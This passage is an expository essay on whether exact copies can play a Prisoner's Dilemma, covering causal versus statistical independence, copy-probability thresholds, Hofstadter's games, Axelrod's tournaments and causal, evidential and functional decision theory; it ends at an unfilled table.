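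The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez made a similar objection to Lewis's claim that playing against a replica is a form of Newcomb's problem. He argued that the comparison works only if the players are very confident that they are replicas, but players that confident have already ruled out the outcomes in which only one defects. From their point of view, the game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Céspedes (2013) rejects this argument and defends Lewis in *There are replicas and replicas*.

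Binmore also has a more general reason for denying that anyone cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He treats payoffs as records of what people would choose. As Lehtinen explains, Binmore gives Adam a higher payoff for defecting on a cooperator because Adam would defect if he knew that Eve was going to cooperate. If Adam would also defect knowing that Eve was going to defect, he should defect whatever he guesses she will do. Someone who cooperates cannot have had those payoffs, so he was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

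Lehtinen agrees that players should defect because he finds the dominance argument compelling, but he does not think choices can define the payoffs in this way. Adam never chooses between all four outcomes while he is playing. He also does not know Eve's move, so when Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew it, Binmore is analysing a different game and breaking his own rule. Lehtinen adds that if we may consult choices the players do not face, we could just as well offer them a choice between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and they would choose mutual cooperation.

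Even Binmore's way of assigning payoffs seems to produce a Prisoner's Dilemma for copies. An experimenter could tell one copy that its opponent has already cooperated before it chooses. The two moves would then no longer have to match, because this copy would have information the other lacked. If it wanted only the largest payoff for itself, it would presumably defect and take 3 instead of 2. If told that its opponent had defected, it would also defect and take 1 instead of 0. These choices give each copy the payoffs of the standard example, even though the copies never have this information when they play each other.

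### Two kinds of independence

Binmore's argument is strongest when one player's move really does fix the other's. Bonanno describes a person who thinks she is in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, while her opponent is a computer that will receive her move and repeat it. If she cooperates she will get 2, and if she defects she will get 1. She is the only one with a choice to make, as Binmore says of the twins. (Bonanno points out that she could still rationally defect if she didn't know how the computer worked and thought it would defect regardless.)

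Copies in separate rooms don't work like this, because neither receives the other's move or can influence it. The table compares them with the computer and with a pair of strangers.

| Opponent | Does the player's move influence the opponent's? | Are the two moves statistically independent? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger in another room | No | Yes, on the usual assumption |
| A copy in another room | No | No |
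| A computer that repeats the player's move | Yes | No |

Two moves are causally independent if neither influences the other, and statistically independent if learning one would not change how likely the other is. Copies' moves are causally but not statistically independent, so whether copies can play a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on which kind of independence the game requires.

Bonanno points out that the formal definition of a game does not mention what the players believe. It therefore cannot require them to believe that their moves are uncorrelated. But many theorists read causal independence into the definition. Bonanno quotes William Harper, who describes causal independence as part of the idealisation behind a payoff table, and Robert Stalnaker, who says independent choice means that one player's choice cannot influence what the others believe or do. Copies in separate rooms satisfy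 both descriptions.

Statistical independence has a narrower use, in calculating average payoffs when players randomise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that players who could correlate their random choices could reach average payoffs that are impossible when they randomise separately. Suppose T is 6 and a single coin toss decides which player defects. Each player then averages 3, compared with at most about 2.33 if both cooperate with the same probability but randomise separately. The coin changes how often each outcome occurs but not the four payoffs in the table.

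The copies' payoff table is unchanged too. If one machine sent "cooperate" and the other sent "defect", they would receive 0 and 3, as strangers would. Both moves are also open to each copy in the ordinary sense, since nothing outside its own decision process prevents either one. If Binmore's restriction were built into the rules, the organiser would have to reject a pair of different moves or change one of them.

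Bonanno makes a related distinction between what is causally possible and what a player believes is possible. A player may be certain that an outcome will not happen even though the game's causal structure allows it. This offers a reply to Bermúdez, because the mismatched outcomes remain causally possible even when players are confident that they are replicas and so believe those outcomes will not happen.

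The standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma also needs this distinction. If it is common knowledge that both players are rational and that rational players defect, each is certain that both will defect. They have ruled out three of the four outcomes, which is more than the copies have ruled out. If being certain that an outcome won't happen removed it from the game, these players would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma once they had worked out that both would defect.

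For exact copies, the mismatched outcomes are impossible in a stronger sense, because no deterministic program could produce two different moves from the same input. But determinism also restricts games between different programs. If a program that always cooperates meets an unrelated program that always defects, only one of the four outcomes can occur. We can still describe their game with all four payoffs, since the table gives the result of each pair of moves whether or not these programs could produce it.

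Rewriting the code that both copies run can only switch them between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, whereas rewriting one of the unrelated programs can change its move without changing the other's. But this difference does not show that one copy's move influences the other's.

Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green looked for a case in which the laws of nature would require two players' moves to match even though neither influenced the other. According to Bonanno, they suggested a counterpart to the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen experiments, in which measurements of separated particles give correlated results. They thought this might make sense of identical players but admitted that it might be controversial. For ordinary copies, a shared program is enough to make the moves match.

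### Believing in the match

If causal independence is enough to make a game a Prisoner's Dilemma, copies can play one and know that their moves will match. Whether a player may rely on that knowledge when choosing is a further question. Bonanno considers a player who reasons, "If I cooperate, so will the other player, and if I defect, so will the other player." Cooperating is the best choice for a player who believes this, so a critic has to show that the belief itself is irrational.

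Critics usually do this by requiring players to keep the same beliefs about their opponents while comparing their own moves. A standard definition of rational choice, from the game theorist Robert Aumann, implicitly includes this requirement, and under it cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is always irrational. To find out what this definition assumes, Oliver Board compared it with one that judges a move by what the player believes would have happened if it had moved differently. The two definitions agree exactly when players believe that changing their own move would not change their opponents' moves. Without that assumption, Board's definition allows both players to cooperate, so the payoff table alone is not enough to prove that cooperation is irrational.

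A player can believe that her opponent's choice will match hers without thinking that her choice causes it. Aumann himself gave an example in which one player expects two others to act alike because both went to business school, although neither influences the other. Bonanno asks why a player couldn't hold the same kind of belief about herself and one opponent. Wolfgang Spohn has proposed a type of equilibrium in which the players see their moves as effects of a common cause, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one example. Bonanno concludes that belief in a match may be far-fetched but is not necessarily irrational.

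The business-school example is slightly different, however, because the player there predicts two moves and chooses neither. Someone facing a copy has to use a correlation that includes the choice she is still making. Bonanno has shown that her belief that the moves will match can be coherent, but a defender of dominance can accept that belief and still say that only the effects of her choice should count.

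Leslie (1991) takes the opposite view. He imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his exact double does whatever he does. If he wants to kill a bird in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" the other bird's death. He admits that this isn't true causation, but he thinks it ensures an outcome just as well.

Leslie and the defender of dominance can thus agree that copies have separate interests and do not influence each other, and still disagree about whether to cooperate, so classifying the game correctly does not settle that question. Binmore's classification would not justify defecting against an exact copy. On his account, if the moves must match, the player is choosing between payoffs of 2 and 1, and should take the 2.

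## What is left to choose when both moves must be the same

If both moves must be the same, the puzzle is trivial. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, with payoff R, and mutual defection, with payoff P. R is larger than P by definition, so the player should cooperate.

The same reasoning works for every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T and S are the payoffs for outcomes that cannot happen. If T rose to a million in the standard example, the player would still be comparing 2 with 1. The player also does not have to work out what the opponent believes, how clever it is or how it would treat a stranger. Hofstadter made this comparison for his twenty friends, each of whom played against the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, and he thought that settled the matter. He even denied that his letter had offered them a choice, comparing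 them to schoolchildren, who do not choose the answer when they divide 507 by 13.

### Obvious in both directions

Several of the friends found it just as obvious that they should defect. David Policansky said that Hofstadter was in effect asking him to press one of two buttons, knowing only that button D paid more. Dorothy Denning reasoned that she would always do at least as well by defecting. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it when his choice would not affect anyone else's. Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

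The defectors' calculation is as short as Hofstadter's and requires as little knowledge of the other players. Scott Buresh tried to estimate what they would do. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. But as Hofstadter pointed out, any other estimate would also have favoured defecting.

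Expecting the others to make the same choice did not necessarily lead a player to cooperate either. Policansky seems to have expected this, yet he defected. He opened his call by asking for his $19, which is what each player would get if all twenty defected.

Artiom Fiodorov shows how little separates the two calculations in Chalkdust's *Breaking out of the prisoner’s dilemma*, an article in a mathematics magazine. His game has T = 3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. If the player cooperates with probability p₁ and the opponent with probability p₂, the player's expected payoff is

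3p₂ − p₁(1 + p₂).

If p₂ is fixed, raising p₁ lowers the total, so the player should never cooperate. Fiodorov then supposes that the opponent is a clone, so p₂ always equals p₁. If p is the probability they share, the formula becomes 2p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so the player should always cooperate.

Both calculations use the same payoffs, but their answers differ because p₂ stays fixed in one and changes with p₁ in the other. The two sides disagree about which of these a player should assume. Algebra cannot settle that, so anyone who calls the puzzle trivial has already taken a side. Binmore would say that making the two probabilities equal changes the game.

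### When copies should sometimes defect

Copies that are certain to make the same move only need to compare R with P. Copies that draw their own random numbers can instead share a probability of cooperating, p. The table shows the probability of each outcome, with p = 0.75 as an example in the last column.

| Outcome | Player's payoff | Probability | Probability if p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | p² | 0.5625 |
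| Only the player cooperates | S | p(1 − p) | 0.1875 |
| Only the player defects | T | p(1 − p) | 0.1875 |
| Both defect | P | (1 − p)² | 0.0625 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives the formula that Sasidevan and Sinha use:

p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

Cooperating with certainty is best unless S + T is more than 2R, because mismatched moves give each player half of S + T on average. When S is 0, T must be more than 2R for this exception to apply.

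Suppose each copy independently defects 1 percent of the time in a dilemma that exceeds this limit, with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player is as likely to be the only defector as the only cooperator. Compared with mutual cooperation, it gains 5 in the first case and loses 3 in the second. Both defect in only one game in ten thousand, so the expected payoff rises slightly, from 3 to about 3.02.

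As the copies defect more often, they also defect together more often, which eventually cancels the gain. With these payoffs, the formula reduces to 1 + 6p − 4p². Each copy's expected payoff peaks at 3.25 when p = 0.75 and falls back to 3 when p = 0.5. Finding the best p requires the values of all four payoffs, whereas comparing R with P requires only knowing which is larger.

Sasidevan and Sinha believed theirs was the first solution to allow probabilistic cooperation in a single round, but Hofstadter had already considered the idea in 1983. With the payoffs he gave his friends, the formula becomes 1 + 3p − p², which is highest at p = 1, so he concluded that rolling a die added nothing. One friend, Chris Morgan, decided by tossing a coin. If all twenty had done so, each could have expected $42.75 instead of the $57 they would have received if everyone had cooperated. Hofstadter left readers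 to work out whether randomising would help in another version, where the incentive to defect looked much stronger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a Prisoner's Dilemma "pure" if the players cannot both do better than mutual cooperation by randomising separately. A symmetric dilemma is pure when R is at least half of S + T. The standard example easily meets this condition, and Fiodorov's game only just meets it, since its S + T is exactly 2R.

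Even at the best p, separate draws don't reliably make the moves differ. In the example with T = 8, the moves differ only three times in eight. If a single coin toss decided which copy defects and which cooperates, each copy's average would rise to 4. Exact copies with neither such a signal nor separate random numbers cannot get more than 3.

### Games that reward different moves

In some games, identical copies cannot win. The forum post *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* compares two games in which each player picks heads or tails. In one, both players get a point if their choices match and nothing otherwise. Two exact copies always win this game because they choose for the same reason, even if that reason is as arbitrary as "heads" coming first in the alphabet.

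The other game rewards different choices, so exact copies always fail. Talking beforehand would not help, because they would send the same messages. If they can draw separate random numbers and each picks heads with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so at best they win half the time.

Hofstadter compares defecting to an everyday situation. Two concerts are on at the same time, and you would like your friend Jane to go to the one you will miss and tell you about it. You would trust her report because she shares your taste, but for the same reason she will choose the same concert as you. Hofstadter thinks defecting is similarly self-defeating, because a defector hopes that someone who reasons exactly as it does will reach the opposite conclusion.

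The heads-or-tails games also show that "the same move" can depend on how the moves are named. Swapping the labels on one player's coin turns the game that rewards matching into the game that rewards differing. Ordinary game theory treats these as the same game under different names, but exact copies who choose by name always win the first and always lose the second. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* concludes that superrationality has to treat options differently depending on their names.

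Mismatched labels are less of a problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose button A means "cooperate" for one copy and "defect" for the other. If both simply press A, they will make different moves. But cooperating and defecting have different payoffs, so each copy can tell which button is which. A program that chooses by payoff will make the same move in both machines, whatever the labels. In the heads-or-tails games, the payoffs don't distinguish heads from tails, so the copies have only the names to go by.

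### The Platonia dilemma

In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram within 48 hours, provided that only one of them does. The thinkers cannot contact each other, and the winner may not share the prize.

If all twenty send a telegram they get nothing, and if none of them does they also get nothing. Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. If each of N players sends one with probability p, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

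Np(1 − p)^(N − 1).

The chance of success is highest when p is 1/N. For twenty players, p is 1/20 and the chance of success is 0.95 to the 19th power, or about 38 percent. Each player therefore has slightly less than a 2 percent chance of winning the billion. With two players the chance of success is one half, as in the heads-or-tails game, and it approaches 37 percent as the number of players grows.

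The plan requires players whose dice come up wrong to accept that they have lost. Hofstadter reports that many people object, because a player who sends no telegram cannot win and so has nothing to lose by sending one. If the other nineteen all obey their dice, a single player who ignores a bad roll has a 38 percent chance of winning instead of none. But if everyone with a bad roll reasons like this, all twenty players will send a telegram and nobody will win.

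Hofstadter replies that a player who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to go by the die. For anyone who doubts their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and automatically acts on the result. Chalkdust likens playing against a clone to agreeing on a strategy beforehand and having to stick to it. But real copies have nobody to hold them to an agreement. Once the die has landed, a defender of dominance can again argue that the player should send the telegram, since doing so won't change what anyone else does.

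The dilemma with T = 8 has the same difficulty, since a player that treats the opponent's strategy as fixed will defect even when it draws a random number that means "cooperate". Randomising therefore changes what the copies should agree to do but does not settle the dispute about whether a player should reason as if the copies will all do the same.

Hofstadter also ran a real lottery for readers of his column. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think seriously about the problem. The best plan for that many players was for each to roll a die with 6,667 faces and send a single entry only if one particular face came up. The expected prize would then have been nearly $520,000, allowing for a 22 percent chance that nobody entered.

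More than 2,000 postcards arrived, some asking for so many entries that the prize was practically zero. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, and Hofstadter says that many of those senders thought they were cooperating. If 10,000 people had each done the same, the prize would have been only $100. The right probability of entering depended on how many people were playing, which Hofstadter had to guess. In his one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, cooperating with certainty is the best shared strategy for any number of players.

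### Why the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier for copies

In any symmetric game, two players who make the same move get equal payoffs, so they never disagree about which shared move is best. They may disagree when the payoffs are not symmetric. Fiodorov suggests choosing the strategies that maximize the expected payoff of the player who gets the least, arguing that no player would agree to take less so that another could have more. This relies on a principle of fairness that does not follow from the players being alike.

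The Prisoner's Dilemma is easier than the heads-or-tails games because mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection, so the copies can choose a move by comparing the two payoffs. It is also easier than the Platonia dilemma because the copies don't need to make different moves as long as S + T is no more than 2R.

In the standard example, occasional mistakes also do little harm. Copies that each cooperate 99 percent of the time can expect a payoff of 1.99. Mistakes matter much more in another of Hofstadter's games, which he named after his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Exact copies just have to compare $1,000 with $100. But if each person is 99 percent likely to hold back, the chance that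 all twenty do so is only 82 percent, and at 95 percent it falls to 36 percent. If a player thinks each of the others is less than about 89 percent likely to hold back, pushing the button has the higher expected payoff.

Hofstadter describes how "reverberant doubt" could bring this about. A player who wavers slightly realises that the others are probably wavering too, which is a reason to waver more. Here, the players' similarity increases their doubt, because each player's own hesitation is evidence that the others will push.

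Similar reasoning can be less controversial in a game where neither move dominates the other. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford entry's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting a stag alone is worth nothing. If a hunter thinks a stranger is equally likely to hunt either animal, the expected payoff from hunting the stag is 2, so the hare looks better. Exact copies will make the same choice, so they can compare 4 with 3 and hunt the stag.

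Two copies that both choose the stag in a Stag Hunt have no reason to change their minds afterwards, because a hunter who expects the other to go after the stag does best by joining in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects its copy to cooperate would still get more by defecting alone. The copies' calculation is equally short in both games, but dominance reasoning favors the opposite move only in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

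## How likely it must be that the opponent is a copy

Now suppose the player is unsure whether its opponent is a copy. The opponent is an exact copy with probability q. Otherwise, it is a stranger who cooperates with probability c, whatever the player does. If an organiser picks opponents at random from a large population, q is the share of that population that runs the player's program.

The two outcomes that exact copies can never reach are possible again, so T and S matter. A player that follows evidential decision theory can calculate how large q must be before it should cooperate.

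### A copy or a stranger

If the player cooperates, a copy cooperates too and the player gets R. A stranger gives it R with probability c and S otherwise. The expected payoff from cooperating is therefore

qR + (1 − q)[cR + (1 − c)S].

If the player defects, a copy also defects and the player gets P. A stranger gives it T with probability c and P otherwise, so the expected payoff is

qP + (1 − q)[cT + (1 − c)P].

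Subtracting the second from the first shows that cooperating is better when

q(R − P) > (1 − q)[c(T − R) + (1 − c)(P − S)].

The left side is the probability that the opponent is a copy times what the player gains by cooperating with a copy. The right side is the probability that the opponent is a stranger times what the player loses by cooperating with a stranger, which is T − R if the stranger cooperates and P − S if the stranger defects.

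In the standard example all three differences equal 1, so the condition becomes q > 1 − q, and the player should cooperate if q is more than 1/2. The value of c makes no difference, because cooperating earns one point less than defecting whatever a stranger does. For example, if q is 0.6 and strangers cooperate half the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

With the payoffs Hofstadter gave his friends (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the player also needs to know something about strangers. The condition becomes 2q > (1 − q)(1 + c), or

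q > (1 + c)/(3 + c).

The threshold is 1/3 if strangers never cooperate and 1/2 if they always do. The case for defecting is stronger when strangers cooperate more often, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. At q = 0.4, the player should cooperate only if strangers cooperate less than a third of the time.

Other payoffs reverse this effect. If T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, cooperating instead of defecting loses 2 points against a stranger who defects but only 1 against a stranger who cooperates. The threshold then falls from 2/3 when strangers never cooperate to 1/2 when they always cooperate.

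### Imperfect copies

An opponent may also be neither an exact copy nor a complete stranger. The matching rate a covers this case. If the opponent makes the same move as the player with probability a, whichever move that is, cooperating has an expected payoff of aR + (1 − a)S and defecting has one of aP + (1 − a)T. Cooperating is better when

a > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

In the standard example the threshold is 3/4. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 it is 5/7, or about 0.71. The psychologist Ilan Fischer has used the same formula to predict when people will cooperate with someone they consider similar to themselves.

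These figures are higher than the thresholds for q because strangers sometimes match too. If q is the chance of an exact copy and strangers cooperate half the time, then

a = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

A 50 percent chance of a copy therefore gives a matching rate of 75 percent, so the two thresholds agree in the standard example. A matching rate of 50 percent means there is no connection between the players' choices. A player told that an opponent is "75 percent like you" needs to know whether this is the chance of facing an exact copy or the matching rate. In the standard example, a 75 percent chance of a copy is well above the threshold, but a 75 percent matching rate leaves the player indifferent.

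Unless strangers cooperate exactly half the time, the player's matching rate depends on its move. The rate is q + (1 − q)c for a cooperator and q + (1 − q)(1 − c) for a defector, and the average of the two is still (1 + q)/2. In the standard example only this average matters, but with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the separate rates matter too. If the rate is 90 percent for cooperators and 50 percent for defectors, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 3, so the player should defect. If the two rates are swapped, the average is still 70 percent, but cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.5 and defecting 1.4, so the player should cooperate.

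In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) answer the objection that nobody meets identical copies of themselves. They think it is prudent to cooperate even with an opponent that is guaranteed to make the same move only 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs in the standard example, which also comes from their paper, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.2 for defecting.

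They also imagine an AI agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against its programmers, who know how it works and can predict its move with 90 percent accuracy. But the matching rate reaches 0.9 only if the programmers also make the move they predict. If they defect no matter what they predict, the agent's move is no evidence about theirs, and the agent should defect too.

### Lewis's much lower threshold

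The thresholds above are fairly high because the payoffs are close together. Lewis's payoffs bring the threshold down almost to chance. Each of his prisoners may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other does not take his $1,000. Taking the money counts as defecting, so T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0.

Lewis's "average estimated reliability" is the average of the agent's estimates of two matching rates, one given that it takes the thousand and one given that it leaves the thousand. Leaving the thousand has the higher expected value when this average is more than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005.

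If the opponent is either an exact copy or a stranger, the average equals (1 + q)/2, so Lewis's condition amounts to q > r. A chance just over one in a thousand that the other prisoner is an exact copy would be enough. Lewis allowed that r might be somewhat larger, because an extra thousand dollars means less to someone who already has a million. But even if the thousand were worth a hundredth as much as the million, the threshold for the average would rise only to 0.505.

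The standard example has the same structure, with 1 in place of the thousand and 2 in place of the million, so r is one half and the threshold is 0.75. Lewis's formula doesn't apply to the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, because the gain from defecting depends on what the opponent does.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Chance of a copy (q) must exceed | Matching rate (a) must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
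| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/3 to 1/2, depending on strangers | about 0.71 |
| 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

Anyone who argues for cooperation because people are generally alike therefore has to specify the payoffs. The forum post *A Case for Cooperation* argues that almost everything is correlated, and that two siblings with similar genes, values and experiences are very unlikely to choose independently. That is plausible, and with Lewis's payoffs a slight correlation would be enough to make an evidential reasoner cooperate. But the post uses evenly spaced prison sentences of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, which give the same thresholds as the standard example, so the siblings would have to match at least three times in four. The post accepts that the correlation has to pass a threshold, but showing that two people's choices are not independent is much easier than showing that their correlation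 is that strong.

### Why a causal reasoner defects at every q

Causal decision theory has no such threshold, because under it the player's estimate of the opponent's move is the same whichever move the player considers. Let p be the player's overall probability that the opponent cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, in the standard example, a causal reasoner expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so defecting is one point better whatever p is.

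The chance q that the opponent is a copy affects p, the chance that the opponent cooperates. Suppose a causal reasoner is sure that any copy of it would defect, while strangers cooperate 80 percent of the time. If q is zero, p is 0.8, and the reasoner expects 2.6 from defecting and 1.6 from cooperating. If q rises to 0.9, p falls to 0.08, and the expected payoffs fall to 1.16 and 0.16. Learning that the opponent is probably a copy therefore lowers what the reasoner expects to get, but it gives the reasoner no reason to change its move, because defecting still yields 1 more than cooperating.

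With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the advantage of defecting is 1 + p, where p is the probability that the opponent cooperates. The advantage shrinks as p falls, but it is never less than one point. Lewis would defect at any level of reliability, so for him 0.5005 is only the point where the two theories start to disagree.

A causal reasoner can still care about q if she chooses earlier, when she is writing the program that the machines will run. If both machines run it, her choice helps cause the opponent's move. Suppose the opponent will run her program with probability q and will otherwise be a stranger. She then faces exactly the inequality derived above, so if q is high enough, she should write a program that cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein make this contrast for perfect copies. They agree with causal decision theory that anyone who can alter one agent's code after the copying should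 make it defect, but they think an agent designed to play its own copy should not follow that theory.

### Whether a likely copy makes the game pointless

One might object that the game isn't worth studying if the opponent is almost certainly a copy, because the player only has to notice that R is greater than P. The game would also be useless as a test, since a score earned against oneself doesn't measure how a player treats others.

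Some people have said something close to the first half of this. A commenter on *Other prespective on resolving the Prisoner's dilemma* writes that if the players' moves cannot differ, the game is "just Cake or Death", a reference to a comedy routine in which people have to choose between the two. *A Case for Cooperation* remarks that its result for clones "seems trivial". Both remarks are about opponents who are certain to match, however. The commenter adds that playing an identical copy is really Newcomb's problem, which is odd to call trivial because philosophers have long disagreed about it.

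A player can decide from R and P alone, ignoring T, only if it is certain of a match (q = 1). Suppose that, in the standard example, there is a 1 percent chance that the opponent is a stranger, and that strangers cooperate half the time. An evidential reasoner should then defect if T is above 199. If T is a million, it should cooperate only if the chance of a stranger is less than about two in a million.

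With the less extreme payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an evidential reasoner should defect if q is below 1/3 and cooperate if q is above 1/2, however strangers behave, where q is the probability that the opponent is a copy. Between those values, it has to estimate how often strangers cooperate. In the standard example, its decision changes at 1/2, so it only needs to know whether q is above or below 1/2.

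The two theories agree only when q is below the threshold. Both then advise defecting, and Lewis noted that there is no clash between conceptions of rationality in that case. Above the threshold they disagree, even at q = 1. So if a puzzle is pointless when everyone gives the same answer, this one is pointless only when q is below the threshold.

The worry about testing is stronger. Suppose a tester uses the standard example and pairs a program with its own copy nine times in ten. If the program can detect which kind of opponent it has, cooperating with its copy raises its average score by 0.9, while its choice against strangers changes that score by only 0.1. A good average would then mostly show that the program cooperates with its copy, so the tester should report the two kinds of match separately.

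If the program cannot tell whether its opponent is a copy, it has to choose one move for both cases, and the tester can learn about its reasoning by varying q, the probability that the opponent is a copy. A program that cooperates when q is 1 might be using evidential reasoning, or it might always cooperate. Lowering q to 0.2 would distinguish the two, since only the evidential reasoner would then defect. A causal reasoner would defect in both tests.

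### Clone matches in Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod's tournaments can be used to measure how much playing against a copy of itself contributes to a program's score. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) describes the first tournament. In 1979 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs. He received fourteen and added a fifteenth, RANDOM, which chose each move by a simulated coin toss. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and 200 against a clone of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

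These were repeated games, so they show how far matches against oneself can raise a score, but not what a program should do in a single round. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from every pairing. Each player earns 600 points if both cooperate throughout a match and 200 if both defect throughout. The last column of the table gives the averages recalculated without the matches between a program and its copy.

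| Program | Score against its clone | Average over all 15 matches | Average without the clone match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TAT (1st) | 600 | 504.5 | 497.7 |
| Graaskamp (9th) | 588 | 400.8 | 387.4 |
| Downing (10th) | 202 | 390.6 | 404.1 |
| Joss (12th) | 224 | 304.3 | 310.1 |
| RANDOM (15th) | 450 | 276.3 | 263.9 |

Each program earned about 3 to 11 percent of its total score in the match against its clone. Leaving out those matches changes the final ranking in only one place, with Downing's program overtaking Graaskamp's.

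Self-play could not have made much difference to a program's average score. Going from constant mutual defection to constant mutual cooperation with a clone would add 400 points to a program's total, or about 27 to its average, while the gap between the eighth and ninth programs was 71. The top eight all scored 596 or 600 against their clones, so self-play hardly separated them either. According to Rapoport and colleagues, the order among those eight depended mostly on how they did against Downing's and Graaskamp's programs.

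The clone scores also show that being identical does not guarantee cooperation. Against its clone, Downing's program scored almost exactly what it would have if both had defected in every round. Joss's program usually copied its opponent's last move, but had a 10 percent chance of defecting after the opponent cooperated. Hofstadter explains that in its match with TIT FOR TAT, the first surprise defection set off a long exchange of retaliation, and a later one led both programs to defect for the rest of the match. Two clones of Joss's program, each with its own random numbers, scored almost the same as that pair.

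Graaskamp's program was the one designed to take advantage of meeting itself. Howard reports that it checked whether its opponent was its twin by examining the opponent's first 56 moves, then adjusted its own play. It scored 588 points against its clone, 12 short of the maximum. If the clones always made the same moves, they cooperated in 194 rounds and defected in six. But this was only one match in fifteen, and the program averaged much less against most of its other opponents.

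One in fifteen is also far below the threshold for a single round. A program that had to make the same move against every opponent in this field, without seeing any earlier moves, would have a q of about 0.07. With Axelrod's payoffs, an evidential reasoner should cooperate only if q is at least 1/3, so it would defect here.

The second tournament had 63 entries, so clone matches made up less than 2 percent of each program's games. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT averaged 2.878 points a round, just ahead of a program by Otto Borufsen with 2.861. Even one clone match in 63 could affect a result that close, because a program that always defected against its clone would average about 0.03 points a round less than if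 the two had cooperated. But TIT FOR TAT still won when they ran the tournament without clone matches.

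## What causal, evidential and functional decision theory advise

Two people can agree about every payoff in a single round against a copy and still disagree about the right move, so tournament scores cannot settle what a player should do. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem. He saw it as a conflict between the principle of maximising expected utility and the principle of never choosing an option that another one dominates. His paper also describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, which Lewis later cited as a case where the other prisoner is an extremely reliable replica.

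*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a similar case. An agent and her "psychological twin" know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The payoffs are the ones Lewis used, with dollars standing for utility. The table gives the agent's payoff.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
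| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Which probability each theory uses

Under all three theories, the agent multiplies each payoff by its probability and picks the move with the higher total. The theories differ over what she should suppose when she considers a move.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), she compares her moves by what each would cause. Her move doesn't affect her twin's, so she uses the same probability p that the twin cooperates in both calculations. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000p. Defecting is worth $1,001,000p + $1,000(1 − p), or $1,000,000p + $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. If p is 99 percent, for example, defecting is worth $991,000 and cooperating $990,000. But p is unlikely to stay high, because once she sees that her reasoning leads to defection, she can infer that her twin's does too.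 Both defect, and each leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she evaluates each option by supposing she has learned that she chose it and updating her other beliefs. If the twin is certain to match her, the probability that the twin cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates and 0 given that she defects. She expects $1,000,000 from cooperating and $1,000 from defecting, so she cooperates.

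Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. She supposes first that the procedure outputs "cooperate", and then that it outputs "defect". Her twin runs the same procedure, so both moves change together. She too compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates.

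| Theory | Chance that the twin cooperates if she cooperates | Chance that the twin cooperates if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
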